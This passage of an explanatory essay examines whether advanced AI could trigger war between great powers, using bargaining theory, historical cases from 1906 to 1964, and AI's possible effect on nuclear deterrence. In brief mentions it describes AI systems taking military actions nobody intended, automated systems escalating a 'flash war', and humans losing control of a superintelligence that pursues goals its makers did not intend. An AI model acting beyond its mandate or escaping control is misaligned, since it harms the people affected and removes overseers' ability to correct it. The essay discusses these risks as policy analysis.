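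Diplomats also have less time to settle a crisis if machines are doing the fighting. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns of a "flash war" in his paper for Kreps and colleagues. The name comes from the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Automated weapons or cyber defences on two sides might escalate in a similar way, each treating the other's response as a new attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) also lists speed, accidents and miscalculation by machines among the risks discussed in a growing number of studies.

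Governments can keep people in charge of the most serious decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. For this reason, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* rejects the idea that AI will start a nuclear war anytime soon. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would follow such a rule, especially a weaker state that was losing ground. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate part of a retaliatory launch. Keeping a human in charge also helps less if that person has four minutes to decide, using a large amount of data that AI has sorted and that they cannot check independently.

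### Six pathways, and the case for calm

Four RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, set out six pathways from AI to war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They conclude that AI probably won't cause a major war.

Two of the pathways come from changes in the balance of power. A state that gains a large military or economic advantage may see new opportunities for aggression, and a state that fears falling behind may launch a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. AI could also reduce the lives and equipment that an aggressor would lose. In the disputed territory example, if each side's expected losses from fighting fell from a tenth of the territory's value to a hundredth, the range of splits that both sides prefer to war would shrink from between 40:60 and 60:40 to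 between 49:51 and 51:49. A slight disagreement about the odds of winning would then be enough to prevent a deal.

If AI causes mass unemployment or unrest, leaders may also provoke a conflict abroad to deflect public anger. Finally, an AI system might take a military action that nobody intended, or give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

The researchers doubt that any of this would directly trigger a major war, because what restrained leaders in the past still restrains them. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight catch many errors.

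These restraints protect against some pathways better than others. Nuclear deterrence works best against deliberate aggression and does little to prevent accidents. Oversight and crisis management can contain accidents and correct bad advice, but they take time. Brundage objects that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, military dialogue and new strategic ideas, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. The objection is fair, though the United States and China already have much of what was learned during the Cold War to draw on.

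### The three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, accept that a preventive war over AI is hard to imagine. Leaders may not take superintelligence seriously, a strike might fail to eliminate a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Neither would lightly go to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think either power might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if the alternative were a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. The danger would be greatest if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

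War is one of three risks they see in a race to superintelligence. Another is that the United States could lose the race, since at most one side can win. They think the third, humans losing control of AI altogether, could be far worse than either. Researchers don't yet know how to make sure that a very capable system pursues the goals its makers intend. A race would leave less time to find out, and the least cautious project might decide the outcome for everyone. Racing would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on safety.

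Aschenbrenner's plan is for the United States to race ahead in AI and use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that this assumes China would not start a preventive war while the lead was growing. The plan also assumes that China would believe American promises about what would happen afterwards, so it faces the same commitment problem.

They also doubt that the race has begun. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons, and China does not, at least in public, behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They trace the talk of a race mostly to Americans, many of them in the technology industry. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for instance by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would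 want to hide. But if they are right, American efforts to win could push China into the race that Americans fear, as the security dilemma predicts.

### How AI could make war less likely

Kreps argues that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than reaching it slowly. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when everyone expects something transformative and nobody knows how close anyone else is. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, deeply uncertain about each other, went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave fewer chances to miscalculate. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions, and so avoid some of the misunderstandings that escalate crises.

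Her argument depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and estimates of computing power. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its progress while its rival stays secretive may be at a disadvantage. A fast race would probably make states more tempted to hide their progress.

Clearer information about the balance of power helps when states would fight only because they disagree about their odds of winning. It doesn't help a declining state that understands its odds and sees them getting worse, and faster AI progress makes that state's position more desperate. Powell observes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. A fast and open AI race might therefore prevent wars of miscalculation while making preventive war more tempting.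 Which effect would be larger depends on how much power AGI brings. If it brings little, Kreps is probably right that seeing this sooner would calm everyone down.

Economic growth could also make war less likely if, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, it largely removed scarcity as a source of conflict. States with plenty of cheap energy and food would have less reason to fight over oil or farmland. But the disputes most likely to set the United States against China, such as Taiwan's status, are mainly about sovereignty and security, which growth doesn't make more plentiful.

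Growth could even make the commitment problem worse. If AI doubled the yearly value of the stake from next year, the rising state could still hand over only this year's smaller stake, while the declining state would have twice as much to lose later. For a shift from 0.5 to 0.6 within a year, war would be rational at weighted costs of up to 1.3 years of the present stake, compared with 0.4 without growth. The effect of growth on peace therefore depends on whether it makes states care less about the disputed stake or makes that stake more valuable.

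Better monitoring is more promising, because AI could help inspectors notice a violation early, which would reduce uncertainty on both sides. Monitoring alone would not make a promise binding. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that an agreement holds only if breaking it leaves the violator much worse off. Monitoring would help with this too if it gave the other side enough warning to respond before the balance of power had shifted.

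Rendall and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that AGI might let countries make commitments they could not break. For example, two states might let an AI system that neither could override divide the gains. If this worked, the declining state could believe the rising state's promise to share the gains fairly. But the system would have to be ready before the power shift it was meant to make safe, and the weaker side would have to trust a machine that its rival might have built.

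## What do earlier technological transitions show?

The bargaining models predict that a state is most likely to attack when it expects a rival to gain strength quickly and thinks it would lose little by fighting now. No government has yet watched a rival go through an intelligence explosion, so the closest evidence is how leaders behaved when earlier technologies threatened to shift power. There are too few cases to prove much, and the famous ones probably make attacks look more common than they are, because historians write more about crises than about shifts that passed quietly.

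### The naval race

In December 1906 the Royal Navy put HMS *Dreadnought* into service. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns, while most battleships carried four, and could outrun any of them. Britain had many more of the older battleships than Germany, and the new design made that lead much less valuable. British admirals went ahead anyway because the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships, and they preferred that Britain be first.

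Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval building programme, wanted a fleet that was smaller than Britain's but strong enough that Britain, even if it won a battle, would lose too many ships to stay ahead of other navies. Even a smaller fleet was a serious threat to Britain because it imported most of its food. But the naval balance would shift slowly, since a battleship took two or three years to build, and the construction was hard to hide.

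The British still misjudged German shipbuilding. In 1909 ministers suspected that German yards were secretly starting ships early, and warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by 1912. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", the government ordered eight ships instead of four. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the larger programme, later wrote that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts.

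Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain destroy the German fleet in port, as it had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen a century earlier. The king reportedly told Fisher that he must be mad. Britain had a safer option because it could afford to build more ships than Germany. When war came in August 1914, Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 18 or so, and Germany had already begun to put more of its money into its army. The naval race had soured relations and pushed Britain towards France and Russia, but it did not start the war. However, a country that expected to fall permanently behind within months would not have the years that Britain had to outspend its rival.

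### July 1914

In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing strength on land. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan and planned to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917. French loans were paying for railways to carry them to the German frontier. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its forces, so faster Russian mobilization would ruin it. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". According to the foreign minister's later account, Moltke argued in the spring of 1914 for a preventive war before Russia finished rearming, which he expected to take two or three years.

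This is close to a pure commitment problem. Germany expected its position to get worse by a known date, and no Russian promise could have reassured it. German leaders also badly underestimated how much the country would lose by fighting, and about two million German soldiers died in the war that followed.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor gave a different explanation in his book *War by Timetable*, in which the railways left statesmen with no choice. To mobilise, a general staff had to call up reservists and move them in thousands of trains, in a fixed order that officers had spent years working out. On 29 July the Tsar ordered a partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary only. His generals objected that this would throw the railways into confusion and leave Russia exposed if Germany joined in, and the next day he ordered a full one. German troops had to seize the Belgian railway junction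 at Liège within days of mobilising, so for Germany, mobilisation meant invading a neutral country almost at once. On 1 August the Kaiser, briefly believing that Britain might keep France out of the war, told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise such a thing. (The general in charge of the railways later wrote a book to show that he could have done it.)

Taylor's explanation fits the last few days of the crisis better than the earlier weeks. Marc Trachtenberg, another historian, has argued that the leaders understood what mobilisation would lead to and ordered it anyway. Austria-Hungary and Russia had both partly mobilised in the winter of 1912–13, then stood down. In early July, weeks before any timetable mattered, Germany had promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia. The timetables did leave leaders less time to change their minds. A cyberattack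 that would work only until the other side repaired a particular flaw could put similar pressure on a government, but only if its plans were built around striking first, as Germany's were.

### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israeli leaders believed that it would give Saddam Hussein nuclear weapons within a few years. A few bombs would have been enough to threaten the existence of Israel, a country of four million people, most of whom lived near the coast. Prime Minister Menachem Begin, who had lost most of his family in the Holocaust, saw the reactor as a threat to the country's survival. He wanted to strike before it held fuel, because bombing it after that might spread radioactivity over Baghdad. He also feared that he would lose the election due on 30 June to a party that would not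 act. Israel's heads of foreign and military intelligence both opposed the attack.

The risks turned out to be low. There was one main target, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, didn't retaliate. The United States joined the UN Security Council's unanimous condemnation and delayed some aircraft deliveries for a few months.

People still disagree about whether the attack worked. It destroyed a reactor that Israel knew about, but Iraq then started a secret programme to enrich uranium, with a staff that grew from hundreds to thousands. Foreign inspectors discovered its size only after the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, concluded that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that the attack strengthened Iraq's determination to get them. Defenders of the attack reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

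### The American atomic monopoly

From August 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Americans could foresee that the Soviet Union would eventually be able to destroy their cities, and some wanted to prevent this by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

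The American monopoly on atomic bombs was much weaker than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in July 1946 and thirteen a year later. None were assembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. The United States had also sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet army could probably have overrun Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

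American officials also thought they had more time than they did. The CIA's best guess for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, and it repeated that date in a paper of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. Officials therefore never believed that their nuclear monopoly was about to end. Truman objected to preventive war on principle as well. In 1950, when some officers and one member of his administration were publicly advocating it, he called it "the weapon of dictators".

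American leaders considered preventive war again as the American and Soviet arsenals grew. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. His government formally rejected preventive war in 1954. American restraint in the 1940s is encouraging, but that government could not have won quickly and did not think it had to decide, so its restraint is weaker evidence of what a government would do if it expected a quick victory and had only months to act.

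### Whether to bomb China's nuclear programme

The American debate over China in 1963 and 1964 is a better test, because officials knew that a Chinese bomb was close and studied an attack in detail. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Kennedy talked about an "anonymous airplane" that might destroy China's few nuclear facilities. At a White House meeting in June 1963, someone raised the possibility of an "accidental drop" on them. The National Security Archive found that phrase, which the State Department's official history had left out, in the diary of Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission (*The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear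 Facilities*, 2014).

In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote a study of how to make China accept a test ban. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attack, according to Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. In September the son of Taiwan's leader proposed a commando raid with American help. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes, which would have to carry 300 to 500 men far inland. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they suggested looking into nuclear weapons instead.

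US officials disagreed about how much a Chinese bomb would matter. One Pentagon office warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might mean 100 million American deaths (Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). Analysts at RAND and in the State Department expected China to stay cautious because it would remain much weaker than the United States. China did stay cautious. It said on the day of its test that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it did not deploy missiles able to reach all of the United States until 1981, and then only a few.

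The most influential sceptic was Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, Johnson (1964) calculated that an attack would at best stop production for four or five years. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again, probably against better defences. It could not be sure of finding every production site, and research laboratories looked like any other building in aerial photographs. It would probably also have had to kill China's nuclear scientists to do permanent damage. Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb would not be dangerous enough to justify the political cost and the risk of war.

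Johnson was right to doubt the intelligence. Analysts expected a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou had produced its first bomb-grade uranium in January 1964, three months before Johnson completed his study, but analysts believed that the plant was unfinished. China was building its plutonium reactor at Jiuquan, where it also assembled the bomb, but Jiuquan was not one of the two known production sites listed in the study. On 15 October, the day before China's test, CIA scientists predicted one within six to eight months.

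By then Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, had decided against an attack. On 15 September his senior advisers agreed that a Chinese test was preferable to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he accepted their advice. They still hoped for Soviet help, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told Kennedy's envoy in Moscow in July 1963 that a nuclear China would become "more restrained". In September 1964 the Soviet ambassador told the White House that Chinese weapons were of no importance to either superpower. Johnson was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace, and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Instead of bombing, the United States tried to slow the Chinese programme by restricting trade in advanced technology, much as it now restricts exports of AI chips.

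Burr and Richelson caution that nobody can know what Kennedy would have done. He never saw either of Robert Johnson's studies, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, was still drawn to the idea of using force after Kennedy's death. So the outcome may have depended partly on who was president. It also depended on officials having more than a year to study the problem, during which the most alarming estimates lost support. A government facing very fast AI progress might have to decide based on its first impressions.

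### Attacks on nuclear programmes in general

Five cases chosen for their fame could easily mislead, so a larger set is useful. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* finds that states have attacked nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Many of these attacks, including the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in Norway in the Second World War, took place during wars that had started for other reasons.

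Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. Comparing pairs of states, they found that this was more likely if the two had recently fought each other, if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The estimate for recent fighting was 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. FORRT's entry on the study records that other researchers got the same result when they reran the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the interpretation is right.

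In a working version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) also found evidence against the common view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters such attacks. States accepted significant consequences if they thought the threat was serious enough. The China debate fits this finding reasonably well. American officials worried a great deal about retaliation and world opinion, but after deciding that a Chinese bomb would be tolerable.

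This finding can't be applied directly to the United States and China today. Every target in the data lacked nuclear weapons, so the retaliation that failed to deter was never nuclear. The data end in 2000, but two later cases fit the same pattern. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, when neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The importance of leaders' perception of the threat is the part of the finding most likely to apply to AI, and perceptions of AI vary even more widely than perceptions of a Chinese bomb did.

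### Why international control failed in 1946

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, published a plan that March. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, argued that inspectors could never reliably police dozens of national atomic programmes. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. Any country caught mining uranium for itself would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess at its intentions. A country that seized the authority's plants would still need perhaps a year to make bombs, which would give the others time to respond.

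Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June, added automatic punishment for violators that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that the United States should destroy its bombs within three months, and that controls could follow. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's version by ten votes to none, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

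Both sides faced a commitment problem in the quarrel over who should go first. If the Soviet Union accepted inspections first, it would reveal its military sites and give up its programme, and the United States might then keep its bombs. If the United States disarmed first, it would lose its only advantage over a much larger army in exchange for promises from a closed society. Congress made matters worse that summer by passing an atomic energy law that forbade sharing the technology.

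Stalin's determination to build a bomb was probably a bigger obstacle than Baruch's terms. He had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, and his spies had already supplied the design of an American bomb. He expected to catch up within a few years, so he had little reason to accept permanent second place. Better terms might have prolonged the talks, but it is hard to see what would have persuaded him to stop.

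### Did agreement need a near-disaster?

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements within seven weeks. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they had struggled to communicate quickly. One of Khrushchev's letters took most of a day to reach Kennedy, and to save time Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would withdraw the missiles. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". In August, together with Britain, they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

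The hotline between Washington and Moscow followed directly from the Cuban missile crisis. Experts had proposed such a link before, but the communication delays of October 1962 made it urgent. It was also cheap, and neither side had to give up any weapons for it.

Fallout from American and Soviet tests had alarmed the public since the mid-1950s, and formal negotiations for a test ban began in 1958. They stalled over underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out and banned only tests that each country could detect from outside the other's borders. The crisis seems to have made both leaders willing to settle, but they still needed a treaty that did not depend on trust.

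Even this success had an aggressive side. The diplomat Kennedy sent to Moscow to negotiate the test ban also asked Khrushchev about action against China. Fear of China, as well as of each other, helped bring the superpowers together. Burr records that Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in late 1963 that American interest in a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was "95%" due to China. The superpowers reached that treaty in 1968 without another crisis like Cuba. In 1959, three years before the missile crisis, they had also agreed to keep weapons out of Antarctica.

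So a near-disaster was not strictly necessary, and it also had drawbacks. Soviet leaders had backed down over Cuba when they had a weaker nuclear arsenal than the United States, and they spent the following years building missiles so that they would not have to back down again. The two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

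### Testing a current use of history

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, compares the present with the years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic estimated that others would match the model in six to 18 months. Ferguson thinks China might fear an American cyberattack during that time and decide to move first. He expects it to move against Taiwan, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and daring the United States to resist. If that worked, China could gain control of the island's chip factories. To avoid this, Ferguson wants an arms control agreement on AI as part of a broader détente.

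The late 1940s only partly support Ferguson's warning. Stalin did not go to war to break the American nuclear monopoly, but he did blockade West Berlin in 1948, before he had a bomb. This shows that a state behind in the most important weapon may still take large risks over an exposed outpost. However, Stalin was reacting mainly to Western plans for a separate West German state, and West Berlin had nothing he needed for a bomb. Taiwan's chip factories would be a much bigger prize if they kept running. That is doubtful because they depend on foreign machines, parts and software, although Ferguson thinks that threats to cut off support or destroy the factories have lost credibility.

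Ferguson's case for détente fits the history less well. He says the Soviets would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until they had caught up, but that China needs to negotiate now because it is behind. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, and vulnerable to American bombs, yet it rejected Baruch's plan and raced to build its own. If the analogy holds, China will probably do the same. Ferguson answers that today's American leaders show less restraint than Truman did, so China has more to fear. That might make China more willing to talk, but it also gives China less reason to believe American promises.

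The length of the lead also matters. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, but a lead of six to 18 months would leave little time to organise a confrontation over Taiwan. And China could wait, since its best open-weight model trails by only about three months. Waiting would look like a bad choice only if China expected an intelligence explosion to make a small lead permanent. The atomic monopoly doesn't help in judging whether that would happen, because the American advantage shrank.

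Ferguson is more convincing about perceptions. He believes news reports greatly exaggerated the role of AI in the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, but that they frightened American adversaries anyway. The naval scare of 1909 and the wilder forecasts about China in 1964 suggest that even people with access to secret intelligence can develop this sort of fear.

### Where the analogies fail

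Governments ordered and owned the battleships and bombs in these cases, which had almost no non-military use. Civilian use of atomic energy never caught up with military use. Ferguson counts about 12,300 nuclear warheads and 436 working reactors in the world today. AI, by contrast, is mainly a commercial product. A government that slows it down gives up income and perhaps medical advances, losses the signatories of the test ban did not have to consider. An attack on a large data centre would also cut off services to ordinary businesses, including some in the attacker's own country.

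Private ownership complicates negotiation too. Baruch could offer to hand over American bomb factories because the American government owned them. To make a similar offer about AI, a president would first have to persuade or compel several companies with foreign investors and customers. The companies can also change the balance of power without asking anyone, for instance by publishing a model's weights.

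A lead in AI is more fragile than a lead in nuclear weapons because AI models are easier to copy. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945 but still needed four years to build one, mostly because it had to find uranium and build reactors. A government that stole model weights would need only chips to run them. This could make preventive attack less attractive, since theft is easier and safer. But easy copying would also make an agreement on AI harder to enforce. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan for nuclear control was workable in principle because every bomb required uranium, and inspectors could watch the mines. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, but controlling them becomes less effective as better software reduces the number needed.

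Other countries can also detect a new nuclear power's first test. An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days. In 1964, 11 of 13 American stations detected the electromagnetic pulse from the Chinese test, and dust in the air showed that the bomb contained uranium. A government would have no similar way to detect that a rival's laboratory had started an intelligence explosion. That removes an obvious trigger for an attack, but a worried government might also never get evidence that would reassure it. Robert Johnson's difficulty with research laboratories would apply to a rival's whole AI programme except its data centres.

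Finally, a bomb has no goals and cannot escape. The closest parallel in nuclear history is the fear among physicists during the Second World War that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could calculate from known physics that it would not, but nobody can make a similar calculation to rule out losing control of a superintelligence. This shared danger could encourage cooperation, because no state benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They suggest that countries could similarly share ways to keep AI under control.

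But governments would first have to take the danger seriously. Kennedy and Khrushchev did so after the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when they could see what was about to happen and stop in time. An AI accident might be too small to convince anyone, or so large that it leaves nobody in a position to negotiate.

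## Could advanced AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

The fear of nuclear war that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev still limits how much a country can gain from a lead in any other technology. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but have had little success in coercing it. James Fearon explains why in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his 2025 essay for Kreps and colleagues. Wars used to resemble wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one.

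Much of the argument about AI and war therefore depends on whether retaliation stays certain. If it does, a state with superintelligence might grow very rich and build excellent weapons but still not dare to invade a nuclear rival or threaten its government's survival. The rival would have less to fear from the other state's lead, and starting a war to prevent it would be close to suicidal. If AI made retaliation doubtful, the leading state could dictate terms, and the rival, like the declining state in the bargaining model, would have a strong reason to act early.

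Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival better than they protect its outlying interests. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

### How nuclear forces survive an attack

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Most nuclear powers protect their weapons in several ways, so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. Missile submarines are the hardest to find because they can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound carries far through it. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud cover.

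Nuclear command systems can survive an attack because parts of them are buried deep underground and they have many backups. Some bunkers are about 700 metres down, deep enough to withstand a direct nuclear hit, and the American command network consists of more than 150 systems. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the country.

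An attacker has to defeat all of this at once. If it had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would have only about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten (0.95¹⁰), and a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how good the odds must be. Let V be the value of a successful first strike, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, I the cost of attacking, and π the chance of success. Attacking is worthwhile on average only if

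V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is small enough to ignore, a 60 percent chance of success justifies an attack only if the prize is worth at least two-thirds of the damage from retaliation. At 90 percent, the prize has to be worth only a ninth of the damage, and at 99 percent about a hundredth. So deterrence can weaken long before retaliation becomes impossible, especially if leaders think their country's independence is at stake. The paper then assumes that the loser of a race to AGI could not retaliate at all. Its conclusion that deterrence would fail depends on that assumption, which Fearon disputes.

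### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He says better sensors and analysis would find even the quietest submarines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is more cautious. It distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which new weapons give a state sweeping advantages but leave nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would end deterrence. It suggests that a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide, might help bring about a monopoly.

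Submarine specialists doubt that advanced AI will make missile submarines vulnerable. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found only one real improvement, a gradual one from using AI to analyse sounds from underwater microphones. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that navies can use the same technologies to protect their submarines. Russia and China, which keep theirs mostly near home, could surround them with sensors that detect a pursuer.

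A forecast measured in decades is less reassuring if AI speeds up research. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that the next ten years bring a century of progress. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, the science would be 50 years ahead of what the submarine's designers could have expected at the end of its service life. This is an illustration, and they admit that nobody can yet project how much AI will accelerate science. Even with the science, a navy would have to place enormous numbers of sensors, some in waters its rival controls, and the rival would notice.

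Mobile launchers are more vulnerable to a surprise advance in AI. Governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. A rival couldn't see a software breakthrough happen, so it might not know that its launchers had become easier to find. But it can cheaply make them harder to find with nets over roads and decoy vehicles, even if its AI is worse than the attacker's.

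States sometimes adapt slowly. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but it was never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

Fearon's main objection is that a leader could not be confident that a disarming strike would work. It would need thousands of steps to go right at the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it against the real targets. He can't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success, so a leader using the formula above would not know π. This is a good reason to expect no deliberate attack in peacetime, but a weaker one in a crisis, when a leader may believe that the other side is about to strike anyway.

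### Missile defence

Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when defenders stopped about 99 percent of some 300 missiles and drones. The same success rate against 1,500 nuclear warheads would let 15 through. Long-range missiles are also much harder to stop than the weapons Iran used. They travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, can reach the United States from Russia or China in under half an hour, and can release decoys that cost far less than the interceptors wasted on them. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

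Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the obstacle to missile defense is cost and that AI could remove it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the state building missiles easily wins a spending contest. If AI did most of the engineering and an interceptor cost $100,000, the state building interceptors would win because its rival could not afford to keep up.

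This exposes a gap in Fearon's argument, which assumes that a threatened state can pay for its countermeasures. But Pimpale's example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, while he expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. And if each missile released ten decoys that the defence couldn't tell from the warhead, stopping one missile would cost $1.1 million even with $100,000 interceptors. A rival only months behind in AI could also cut its own costs, so Pimpale's argument is strongest against a state that is years behind.

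Even a perfect missile defence would not stop every weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel under it. Fearon thinks that near-perfect defences would drive other states to similar methods.

A leader might also settle for an imperfect defence. American policy has long been to limit the damage from a nuclear war as far as possible, on the grounds that losing two cities is much less bad than losing twenty. Many scholars think it pointless to destroy 90 percent of a rival's nuclear weapons, because the rest would still devastate the attacker. If AI improved both first strikes and missile defence, American threats to escalate could become more believable even if some retaliation remained certain. An AI lead could then be useful for coercion without ending deterrence.

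### Disabling the command system

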